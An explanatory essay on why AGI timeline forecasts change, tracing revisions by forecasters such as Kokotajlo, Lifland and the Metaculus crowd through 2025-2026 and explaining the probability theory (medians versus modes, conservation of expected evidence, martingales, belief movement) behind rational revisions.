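# Why Forecasters Change Their Minds About When AGI Will Arrive

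## What an AGI forecast says, and how forecasts have moved since 2018

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or another stated AI milestone, will arrive. Researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and online crowds have made such forecasts for years and keep changing them. Many moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, often by more than a year each time.

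A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution that spreads 100% over the possible arrival dates, sometimes with a share for "never". In 2021, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) a somewhat over 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Summarizing this as "Lifland expects it in 2060" leaves out most of the forecast. By July 2022, Lifland had raised the 2036 figure to about 20% and moved the 50% date to about 2050. A revision, properly speaking, is a change like this one in a forecaster's stated probabilities for the same milestone under the same definition.

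These distributions can be very wide. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published new dates for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, and Brendan Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050. Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by five months on the 10% date and by forty years on the 90% date, so most of their disagreement concerns what happens if coding automation does not come soon.

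### The milestones

The usual milestone in large surveys of AI researchers is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Other forecasters leave out physical work by asking when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. That question is about ability, and employers might take years to replace those workers once AI is able to do their jobs.

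The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones that starts with the automated coder. Next is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The third is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines AGI as TED-AI, a stricter standard than matching "skilled humans". The last milestone is superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Instead of the automated coder, the group's earlier work used the "superhuman coder", a similar but somewhat harder milestone.

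Forecasters disagree about how much time separates these milestones. In January 2026, Kokotajlo put the automated coder in late 2029 and TED-AI in December 2030, while Lifland put them in early 2032 and January 2035. A reader who mistakes the coding date for an AGI date can therefore be off by about one year with Kokotajlo's forecast and about three with Lifland's.

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, so a system kept secret would not count. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has a given effect on the physical world, until humans are no longer involved in AI research, until AIs visibly take over, and until everyone is dead. His list also includes the "point of no return", after which human decisions no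 longer change the outcome. One of Kokotajlo's early figures in the record below was a forecast of that point, not of AGI.

### Median, modal year and model output

A forecaster can truthfully give several dates for the same milestone on the same day, depending on which summary of the forecast they report. The median arrival date is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The modal year is the year in which it is most likely to arrive.

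A hypothetical forecaster in 2025 gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 17% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 46% spread thinly over the following decades. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the median falls around the middle of 2030 because the cumulative probability is only 22% by the end of 2027 and 46% by the end of 2029. Forecasts of AGI dates nearly always have this lopsided shape, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but obstacles could delay it for a very long time. The resulting long right-hand tail makes the median later than the mode.

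Many forecasters also build a computer model that takes uncertain inputs, such as the rate at which AI's coding abilities grow, and returns a date. To get a single answer, modellers commonly either run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation) and take the median result, or set every input to its median and run the model once. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose AGI needs two steps, one after the other, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each step's median is one year, so the single run gives two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year, and the median total is eleven years. Eleven years is also the most likely total, with a 48% chance.

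The same arithmetic applies to scenarios written by asking, at each stage, what is most likely to happen next. In the invented case, that method produces a two-year scenario, though an eleven-year wait is more likely. When each step could take much longer than expected, a scenario built from the most likely steps tends to be faster than the most likely overall outcome.

Finally, an all-things-considered forecast, as the AI Futures Project calls it, is a person's actual belief after correcting the model for whatever it leaves out. Before April 2025 the group had built two variants of a model, with medians for the superhuman coder of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's stated median was 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed or missing factors. In January 2026 his corrections to the newer model moved two milestones in opposite directions. He placed the automated coder about a year and a half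 later than the model did, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

### The false revision of January 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, leading to superintelligence. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the launch, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, the one he thought most likely, and also, Alexander admitted, because changing it would be annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for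 speed, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of December 2025, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Newspapers reported the change in January, and the Guardian's story was widely repeated. According to two Romanian articles that repeat its figures, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

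Lifland corrected the mistakes soon afterwards in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Reporters at the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median parameters. They had also assumed that the dates on the group's website were Kokotajlo's view, but the default display used Lifland's parameters. The Washington Post had also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians. Several articles wrongly implied that the team had once been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

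The "before" and "after" figures were different kinds of statistic and came from different people. Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, roughly two and a half years later. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years later. The press was right that both forecasts had moved later. But a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have thought Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by seven years, nearly three times the actual change, and would have confused coding with superintelligence.

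The coverage itself contained the correction. Antena 3's version mentions that 2027 was only a "most likely" estimate and that other team members had later dates, and it quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. Readers close to the subject also made mistakes. On the AI Futures Project blog, a commenter described the change for the automated coder as 2027 to 2031, and one of the authors, evidently Kokotajlo, replied that for him it was more like 2027 to 2029. Lifland accepted part of the blame because the group had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. The group has since switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

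In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the error after it had been corrected, reporting that Kokotajlo had revised a "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034. By then, Kokotajlo had spent most of the year moving his forecasts earlier.

### Changes of question and changes of panel

A forecast can also change because the forecasters are answering a different question. Lifland and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Before that, the group had never settled whether to allow for such slowdowns. Its documentation implied that the forecasts did, but some of the authors were assuming there would be none.

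The condition can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of a milestone by the end of 2028 if AI development continues at full speed, and a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The overall chance that it arrives by then is 40%. If the forecaster reports 40% in spring, then adds the condition and reports 50% in autumn, the forecast rises ten points without any change in the forecaster's beliefs about AI. The group's medians moved slightly sooner in August, and some of that shift may come from the clarification, but we can't tell how much from the medians alone.

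A group's forecast can also shift because its membership changes. If five people have medians of 2029, 2031, 2035, 2045 and 2060, the middle one is 2035. If the person at 2060 leaves and someone at 2030 joins, the middle one becomes 2031, four years sooner, even though nobody has changed their mind. This can happen on Metaculus, where people join and leave questions freely, and in small teams. Three people gave forecasts in the AI Futures Project's August update and six signed the November one, so "all of us" in November included people whose August views the group had not shown.

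The best evidence on why forecasters change their minds comes from one person answering the same question repeatedly, but there is little of it.

### The record to the start of 2026

Kokotajlo has the longest series of personal forecasts, though its early medians are inferred. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human–machine intelligence parity by 2040, on a Metaculus question that he read as something like TED-AI. Lifland, compiling the record years later, guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. In early 2020 Kokotajlo raised the figure to 40%, which Lifland took to mean a median of about 2050. Then in November 2020 Kokotajlo wrote of something like a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. The steepest drop in the series, from about 2050 to 2030 in less than a year, therefore compares Lifland's estimate with Kokotajlo's answer to a different question. Kokotajlo's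 timeline surely became much shorter in 2020, but it is uncertain by how much.

The record is more reliable from 2021 on. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2029 in August 2021 and 2027 by December 2022, where it stayed for two years. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, to the end of 2029 in August, to around 2030 in November, and to December 2030 in January 2026.

Lifland's median started much later and came down more gradually, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2035 by the middle of that year, 2032 in December and 2031 in April 2025. It then moved back to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November, and was unchanged in January 2026. The two forecasters' medians were about 31 years apart in 2021 and about three years apart in April 2025. Both medians then moved later, and Lifland's moved more.

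People discussing AGI timelines often confuse a fixed date with a fixed waiting time. Somebody who says "ten years away" every year is moving the date a year later each time. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from the end of 2022 to the start of 2025, so his expected wait shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. Over the next twelve months he moved the date more than three years later, and the wait grew to nearly five years.

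Like these two, the crowd on Metaculus moved its forecast later during 2025. According to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the forecast date for the first general AI system went from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 by the following January, a shift of two years and four months. Because about a year had passed, the expected wait grew by less, from roughly six and a half years to a little under eight.

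In *AI Timelines*, a written debate from 2023, Habryka asked three people how long it would be until 99% of fully remote jobs were automatable. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years (around 2027). Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy said 13 (around 2036), and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40 (around 2063). Because the wording was the same for all three, different definitions cannot explain the tenfold spread.

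Erdil's median of 40 years still left a real chance of AGI well before the 2060s. He told the others he saw about a 50% chance that the kind of model Cotra relied on, which forecasts AI from growth in computing power, captured all or most of what mattered. If it did, he would more or less agree with her on remote work, but if it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and his dates were far later. Taken at face value, that puts roughly a quarter of his probability within about 13 years (a 50% chance that the model is right, times a 50% chance by then if it is). By 2025 Erdil was giving about 20 years on a closely related question, so his date moved roughly 18 years earlier, while Kokotajlo's barely changed between the end of 2023 and the spring of 2025.

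Other sceptics have also shortened their forecasts. 80,000 Hours cites an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner on how short "long" timelines have become. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, longstanding critics of AGI predictions, used to say that AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if it came at all. They now say it is about ten years away.

The table gives medians, with the date of each statement in brackets. The April 2026 entries for Kokotajlo and Lifland are inferred from their statement that their AGI medians had moved closer by about a year and a half.

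| Forecaster and milestone | Up to 2024 | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AGI | 2070 (2018), 2050 (early 2020), 2030 (Nov 2020), 2029 (2021), 2027 (from Dec 2022) | 2028 (Feb), end of 2029 (Aug), 2030 (Nov) | Dec 2030 (Jan), about mid-2029 (Apr) |
| Lifland: AGI | 2060 (2021), 2050 (2022), 2038 to 2032 (during 2024) | 2031 (Apr), 2033 (Jul), 2035 (Nov) | Jan 2035 (Jan), about mid-2033 (Apr) |
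| Metaculus: general AI publicly announced | – | July 2031 (start of year) | Nov 2033 (Jan) |
| Erdil: remote work, then a closely related question | about 2063 (2023) | about 2045 | – |

### The turn of 2026

Experts began shortening their timelines again early in the year. In late January, 80,000 Hours recorded an episode explaining why timelines had grown longer, and in February it had to add a note about the reversal. The note's author thought the new mood was probably an overreaction, as the calm of the previous October had been in the other direction.

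At the start of April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In April 2026, a year after AI 2027 came out, another forecaster tried to find out whether they were typical by charting everyone who had made repeated forecasts. To be included, a person needed at least two forecasts with specific dates, some indication of uncertainty, and a definition of AGI close to this one: AI can do most purely cognitive labour with better quality, speed and cost than humans. The forecaster followed individuals to avoid the problem of changing panels, but also included the Metaculus community.

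Most people on the chart moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024, with a few exceptions such as Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu. In 2025 the trend reversed. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their forecasts later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier over the year. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who revised their forecast moved it earlier, including the chart's maker.

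The maker acknowledged that the comparison is rough. It generously treats different milestones, such as one person's "superhuman coder" and another's "99% of remote work", as roughly equivalent, and some people had changed their own definitions between forecasts. The forecast dates are rounded to four points (2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026), so a forecast made in August 2025 appears under "late 2025". The uncertainty ranges came in different forms, and the maker converted them to 80% intervals partly by guesswork.

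None of that is likely to reverse the direction of a revision, so the directions are more trustworthy than the sizes. A bigger limitation is that people who looked at the news of early 2026 and kept their dates had no reason to announce it, so the unanimity holds only among those who revised. Those who revised had also all seen the same model releases and read many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

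By August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, changes the group called slight. On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced that all its authors now thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The main cause of the change was a report by the AI evaluator METR on the pace of work at Anthropic.

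These figures can't go directly into the table, because the superhuman AI researcher comes before AGI on the group's ladder. For TED-AI, the authors gave a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028. An author who gave 65% now has an AGI median of 2027 or earlier, while one who gave 35% has a median of 2028 or later. Either figure is a sharp move toward an earlier date for Kokotajlo, whose median in January was December 2030. It also brings him close to the date he held from 2022 until the start of 2025, though that date is now much nearer.

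Mowshowitz also moved his forecast sooner that month, but did not go as far. He thought the November revisions were in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Unless someone slowed development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complained that people should have made many of the revisions months before the METR report appeared.

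## What probability theory asks of a changing forecast

The problem Mowshowitz raises about late revisions extends well beyond the METR report. If a forecaster expects to change their mind, it seems they should do so at once. Probability theory has a precise but weaker version of this idea, which constrains the average of all the revisions a forecaster might make, not the most likely one. It applies to probabilities, not to the median dates that most forecasters publish.

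### How evidence moves a probability

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. To take account of new evidence, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

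*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives an example whose numbers are easy to apply to AI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and is waiting to hear whether an AI system can run a scientific project from start to finish. The forecaster puts the probability of success at 80% if AGI is coming by then and 20% if it isn't. Success has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it would raise the forecast from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (1 to 1). Failure has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and would lower the forecast to just under 6% (1 to 16).

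The forecaster can also work out beforehand how likely each result is. Success has a probability of 32% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), which leaves 68% for failure. Averaging the two possible future forecasts with those weights gives 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%, which is the forecaster's original estimate.

This is no accident of the numbers, and the proof takes two lines. Write H for the claim and E for a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. H can be true along with E or without it, so:

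P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the average of tomorrow's two possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. AI forecasters' name for this result comes from Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Statisticians knew the result earlier, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein.

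Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, but the possible rise and fall need not be equally likely or equally large. In the example, the forecast has a 68% chance of falling by 14 percentage points and a 32% chance of rising by 30. The forecaster knows it will probably fall but has no reason to lower it today, because the larger size of the possible rise offsets the greater chance of a fall.

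The rule also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large rise in their own forecast is. If a forecaster at 20% thought there was a 60% chance of one day reaching 50%, those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future forecasts to at least 30%, above their current 20%. The highest chance they can consistently give is 40%. In general, forecasters should give at most a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold.

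All of this applies only to changes that come from learning something. A commenter on *your future self's credences should be unpredictable to you* gives two exceptions. Someone about to enter a perfectly effective brainwashing machine knows they will come out believing the moon is made of green cheese, but shouldn't start believing it now. Someone who expects to forget a long password by next week still knows it today.

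The average change in a forecast is zero only for someone who doesn't yet know the answer, which complicates the reading of old forecasts. Bayesian Spectacles describes a case with two rival hypotheses at 50% each, in which the expected probability of the first after seeing the data is 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. In the AI trial, the forecast will likewise rise on average from 20% to 41% if AGI is coming by 2030 and fall on average to 15% if it isn't. So if AGI arrives in 2029, even the best forecasters' records will tend to show a climb. That climb doesn't mean they should have started with a much higher forecast, because they couldn't have known then which of the two cases they were in.

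### What passing time does to a date

A quantity is a martingale if its expected future value always equals its present value. By conservation of expected evidence, a rational forecaster's probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2035 is a martingale. This holds only if the event stays fixed. "AGI within ten years" means by 2036 when someone says it in 2026 and by 2037 a year later, so its probability need not stay level on average.

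A forecaster can expect the median arrival date to move, because it is not a martingale. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2026–2028, a 30% chance in 2029–2035 and a 40% chance later. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the median falls in the second half of 2033. Suppose 2028 then ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The forecaster must drop the first 30% and scale the remaining 70% up to 100%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2035 falls from 60% to 30/70, or 43%, so the median moves beyond 2035.

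How far beyond depends on how the forecaster spreads the last 40%. If it is spread evenly over the forty years from 2036 to 2075, the new median is the end of 2040. Three years have passed and the median has moved back more than seven, so the median wait has grown from under eight years to twelve. The new forecast follows entirely from the old one. The forecaster made no error and changed no opinion about AI, although the shift looks like a retreat to an outsider.

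The table compares the forecaster's position in January 2026 with the two positions they might hold three years later. The last column averages those two with weights of 30% and 70%.

| | January 2026 | January 2029, AGI has arrived | January 2029, AGI has not arrived | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | 60% | 100% | 43% | 60% |
| Median date | late 2033 | mid-2027 | end of 2040 | end of 2036 |
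| Mean date | mid-2040 | mid-2027 | late 2045 | mid-2040 |

The probability passes the martingale check, since 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.6. The median fails it by about three years. The mean date also passes, but it is of little use for AGI. It is not finite if a forecaster gives even a 1% chance to "never", and it depends heavily on guesses about the far future if the forecaster takes very long delays seriously.

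The effect of time alone on a median follows a simple formula. If a forecaster gave a share *m* of their probability to the period that has just passed without AGI, the new median is the date that used to mark the point 50% + *m*/2. In the example *m* is 30%, so the new median is the old 65% date. The result depends on the shape of the distribution:

- Someone who sees a constant 10% chance each year always has a median wait of about 6.6 years, so each empty year moves the date back by exactly one year.
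- Someone who is certain that AGI will come within a twenty-year window, with all years equally likely, moves the date by only half a year for each empty year.
- Someone with a concentration of probability in the near future and a long tail after it, as in the example above, can move the date by more than a year for each year that passes.

We can use this formula to estimate how much of Kokotajlo's 2025 revision the passing of time explains. That year he moved his median from 2028 to about two and a half years later. If he had about ten points of probability per year around his median and had given 5% to AGI arriving in 2025, its failure to arrive would have moved his median later by a quarter of a year. To account for the whole two and a half years, he would have needed to put 50% on 2025 alone, which is impossible with a median of 2028. So the passing of time explains only a small part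 of that revision. It explains none of the 2026 revisions, because forecasters moved their medians earlier that year, and a year without AGI can only move a median later.

Waiting can also make an event more likely to come soon even as it becomes less likely to come at all, which people find hard to grasp. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a tourist at a bus stop late in the evening. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running. If it is, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. After fifteen minutes without a bus, the chance that one will come at all has fallen to 43%, by the same arithmetic as the AGI forecaster's. But the chance that it comes in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 14%, because the 43% is spread over three intervals, while the original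 60% was spread over six. With five minutes to go and still no bus, both chances are 20%.

The three psychologists gave this problem, and a matching one about a letter lost in a desk, to 61 students. None worked out a correct set of numbers, and only twelve recognised that the long-term chance falls while the short-term chance rises. In 81 of the 122 answers, the student kept one of the two chances fixed. Several insisted that an 80% chance stays at 80% however many drawers are found empty.

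The post *hope function* applies the problem to someone who checks every year whether anyone has created AI, and argues that this answers a common sneer at technological forecasters. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 sees an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2045, spread evenly over the twenty years. If ten years pass without AGI, that chance falls to 67%, while the chance of AGI in the following year rises from 4% to almost 7%. These two changes are consistent, though a forecaster who reported both would be easy to mock.

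### Whether a foreseeable revision is a mistake

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known case for making predictable revisions to a forecast early. Writing in 2023 about the risk of an AI catastrophe, he described how each new model alarms people who already knew that better models were coming. He thought he had done this himself. In a 2021 report, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the advanced systems that could cause it at 65%. Together those figures imply that if the systems did arrive, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He more than doubled the 5% estimate soon after publication.

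In his example, a person is 80% sure that the next big model will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The person's probability today must then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Someone who says 10% today, while the danger still feels abstract, but will say 50% on meeting the model is inconsistent. A bookmaker could in principle profit by cheaply buying a bet on catastrophe from them now that takes effect only if the model turns out to be scary smart.

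The same check works for arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. They also see an 80% chance that AI agents will finish month-long software projects unaided within two years, and they would raise their AGI forecast to 50% if that happened. Their forecast should then already be at least 40% (0.8 × 50%, plus any chance of AGI by 2035 if the agents don't arrive in that time). To make the figures consistent, they can lower the probability that the agents arrive within two years, decide that the agents would be weaker evidence, or raise their current AGI forecast.

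Whether forecasters should adopt an estimate they expect to hold later depends on whether it would be a better judgement than their present one. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a fear of flying, who knows that they will think a crash much more likely once on board and is right not to adopt that estimate beforehand. He mostly trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more. A sceptic could answer that fluent demonstrations tend to frighten people more than the evidence warrants, so he should keep the calmer, earlier estimate. Probability theory can show that two of a person's estimates conflict, but it can't determine which one is wrong.

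Carlsmith accepts that a revision can be rational even when its direction is predictable. Yudkowsky has taken a harder line, describing the life of a slightly better Bayesian as one of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" while one's own beliefs follow a random walk. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) quotes this remark and disputes it.

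Lewis answers that a rational forecast rarely looks like a symmetrical random walk. Many forecasting questions ask whether something that could happen on any day, such as the death of a head of state, will happen before a deadline. Each day without the event lowers the probability slightly, and on the rare day when the event occurs, the probability jumps to 100%. Nearly all revisions are therefore small decreases. A forecaster who anticipated them by going straight to zero would be overconfident. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* notes that if someone sees a 50% chance of a disaster, spread evenly over ten years, their typical weekly revision is only about a tenth of a percentage point, unless the disaster happens.

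Forecasts can also move repeatedly in one direction for reasons other than deadlines. Lewis uses the example of the 2022 French presidential election, in which Emmanuel Macron was a 60% favourite in January. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think that the next piece of news will probably be good for him. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would cut it to 54%, good news must be twice as likely as bad for the average to stay at 60%. One would then most often see a run of small rises. Each rise is still justified, because the forecaster expected good news but wasn't certain of it.

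New evidence and the passage of time can move a forecast date in opposite directions. If the months after a forecast show that events are keeping pace with the most likely path, the median moves earlier, toward the modal year. If forecasters could learn nothing about AGI until it arrived, each year without it would only push the median later. Real forecasters learn from both the pace of events and AGI's continued absence, so a median that moves later for a year and then earlier again need not mean that anybody reasoned badly either time.

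The essay *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that it can be reasonable for beliefs to move steadily in one direction, although some people advise jumping straight to the end of the trend. It describes a person who thinks that AI will end in catastrophe unless someone finds a way to make it safe, and who believes a solution could turn up at any moment. Every month without one makes this person slightly more pessimistic, but a proven solution would make them much less so. The small chance of that large fall in pessimism balances the steady rise. The essay also recognises that a jump is sometimes right. Someone whose doubts rested on one particular obstacle should drop them all at once if AI has got past it.

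A commenter there adds that a steady trend in someone's beliefs may mean they have updated too much, rather than too little as people assume. Suppose a technical argument for short timelines persuades one expert after another, and each announces a change of mind. An outsider who revises a little after every announcement may end up counting the same argument ten times. Jumping to the end of the trend would then make the error worse, and the right correction is to go part of the way back.

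People who react sluggishly to news still produce one-way runs more often than people who react correctly, so by Bayes' rule a long run should slightly raise the suspicion of sluggishness. One reader of Lewis's essay suggested a likelihood ratio of about two to one for Metaculus, but admitted making the number up. At that ratio, someone who began with even odds of sluggishness would end at 67%, which isn't conclusive. Lewis would instead check calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, in both first forecasts and later revisions. That requires many questions with known answers, but a person's AGI forecasts all concern one event that hasn't happened yet.

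Lewis also warns against the opposite boast, that the crowd keeps moving toward one's own view. If the crowd correctly says 90% on ten questions, a person who says 99% on all of them will see the crowd move toward their view nine times and will be badly wrong once. They will usually seem to have been ahead of everyone else, although they are the worse forecaster. People who held short timelines early and then saw others shorten theirs can't conclude from this alone that they judged the evidence better.

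### Extrapolating one's own slippage

A participant in the online discussion *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* used his past forecasts to predict his future ones. In 2015 he had expected AGI in about ten years, so around 2025. His latest estimate had a median of around 2030. Using what he called the simplest model, he predicted that he would say 2032.5 in 2029 and 2033.75 in 2032. Each delay is half as long as the one before, so if the pattern continued indefinitely, his forecast would converge on 2035.

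He could consistently predict these revisions without saying 2035 straight away, because a median doesn't have to be a martingale. The revisions could come from the passage of time alone. Suppose that at the time of writing he gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, 50% before 2030, 66% before 2032, 70% by the middle of 2032 and 83% by the autumn of 2033. His median is then 2030, the date he reported. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, his new median is the old 70% date, the middle of 2032. If it still hasn't arrived by January 2032, his new median is the old 83% date, the autumn of 2033. These probabilities reproduce both of his predicted revisions and give him no reason to change his forecast now.

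He may instead have meant that his forecasts tend to be too early and that he expects to keep discovering this. If so, he has a reason to change his forecast now, and he can use a fixed event to work out by how much. He can state his probability of AGI by the end of 2030, then estimate the probability he will hold in 2029, counting 100% for every case in which AGI has already arrived. If the first answer is 50% and the second averages 35%, he is contradicting himself, and should either say 35% today or stop expecting his probability to fall. The estimate has to include the cases where AGI arrives early, because someone who imagines only futures in which they are still waiting will always foresee a later date.

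There was little evidence for such a habit in any case. Two forecasts give only one revision, and one revision can't show that each delay is half as long as the one before. His forecast also moved only five years, from 2025 to 2030, while more than five years passed, so his expected wait had become shorter.

### Measuring how much a forecast moves

The total size of a forecaster's revisions can reveal more than their direction, which reveals little. Augenblick and Rabin compare movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, so a change from 20% to 50% adds 0.3², or 0.09. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that, for a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Forecasters who keep changing their minds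 should therefore, on average, be getting correspondingly closer to certainty.

The proof needs only the martingale property. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, so the first bracket on the right is a fixed number. The second has an expected value of zero, because tomorrow's probability must equal today's on average. The two quantities are therefore equal in expectation, whatever kind of news comes in.

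For example, an observer about to watch two tosses of a fair coin starts with a 25% probability that both will come up heads, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 5/16. Each of these happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty. The average must be the same for any question that starts at 25% and is eventually resolved.

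Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by some fixed date goes from 20% to 50%, then to 25% and then to 45%. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.04, which give a total movement of about 0.19. A rational forecaster starting at 20% should expect a total movement of 0.16 over the whole life of the question. This forecaster has already exceeded that, while their uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to about 0.25.

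That evidence doesn't show that the forecaster is irrational, because the theorem concerns averages and a single forecast can move more than average by chance. Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit on movement that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding on any one question. For a starting point of 20%, the limit is about 2.2, more than eleven times the movement here. Reaching it would take about two dozen swings of 30 points.

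This limit is cautious because it has to hold for every possible sequence of news. A rougher check applies the rule about averages to each step. From 20%, the chance of reaching 50% is at most 40%. From 50%, the chance of dropping to 25% is at most 67%, and from 25%, the chance of climbing to 45% is at most 56%. Multiplying these shows that, before the first revision, a rational forecaster could have given at most about a 15% chance of making all three changes. Such a path is unusual, but it isn't strong evidence that the forecaster was irrational, especially if somebody picked it out afterwards because it looked erratic.

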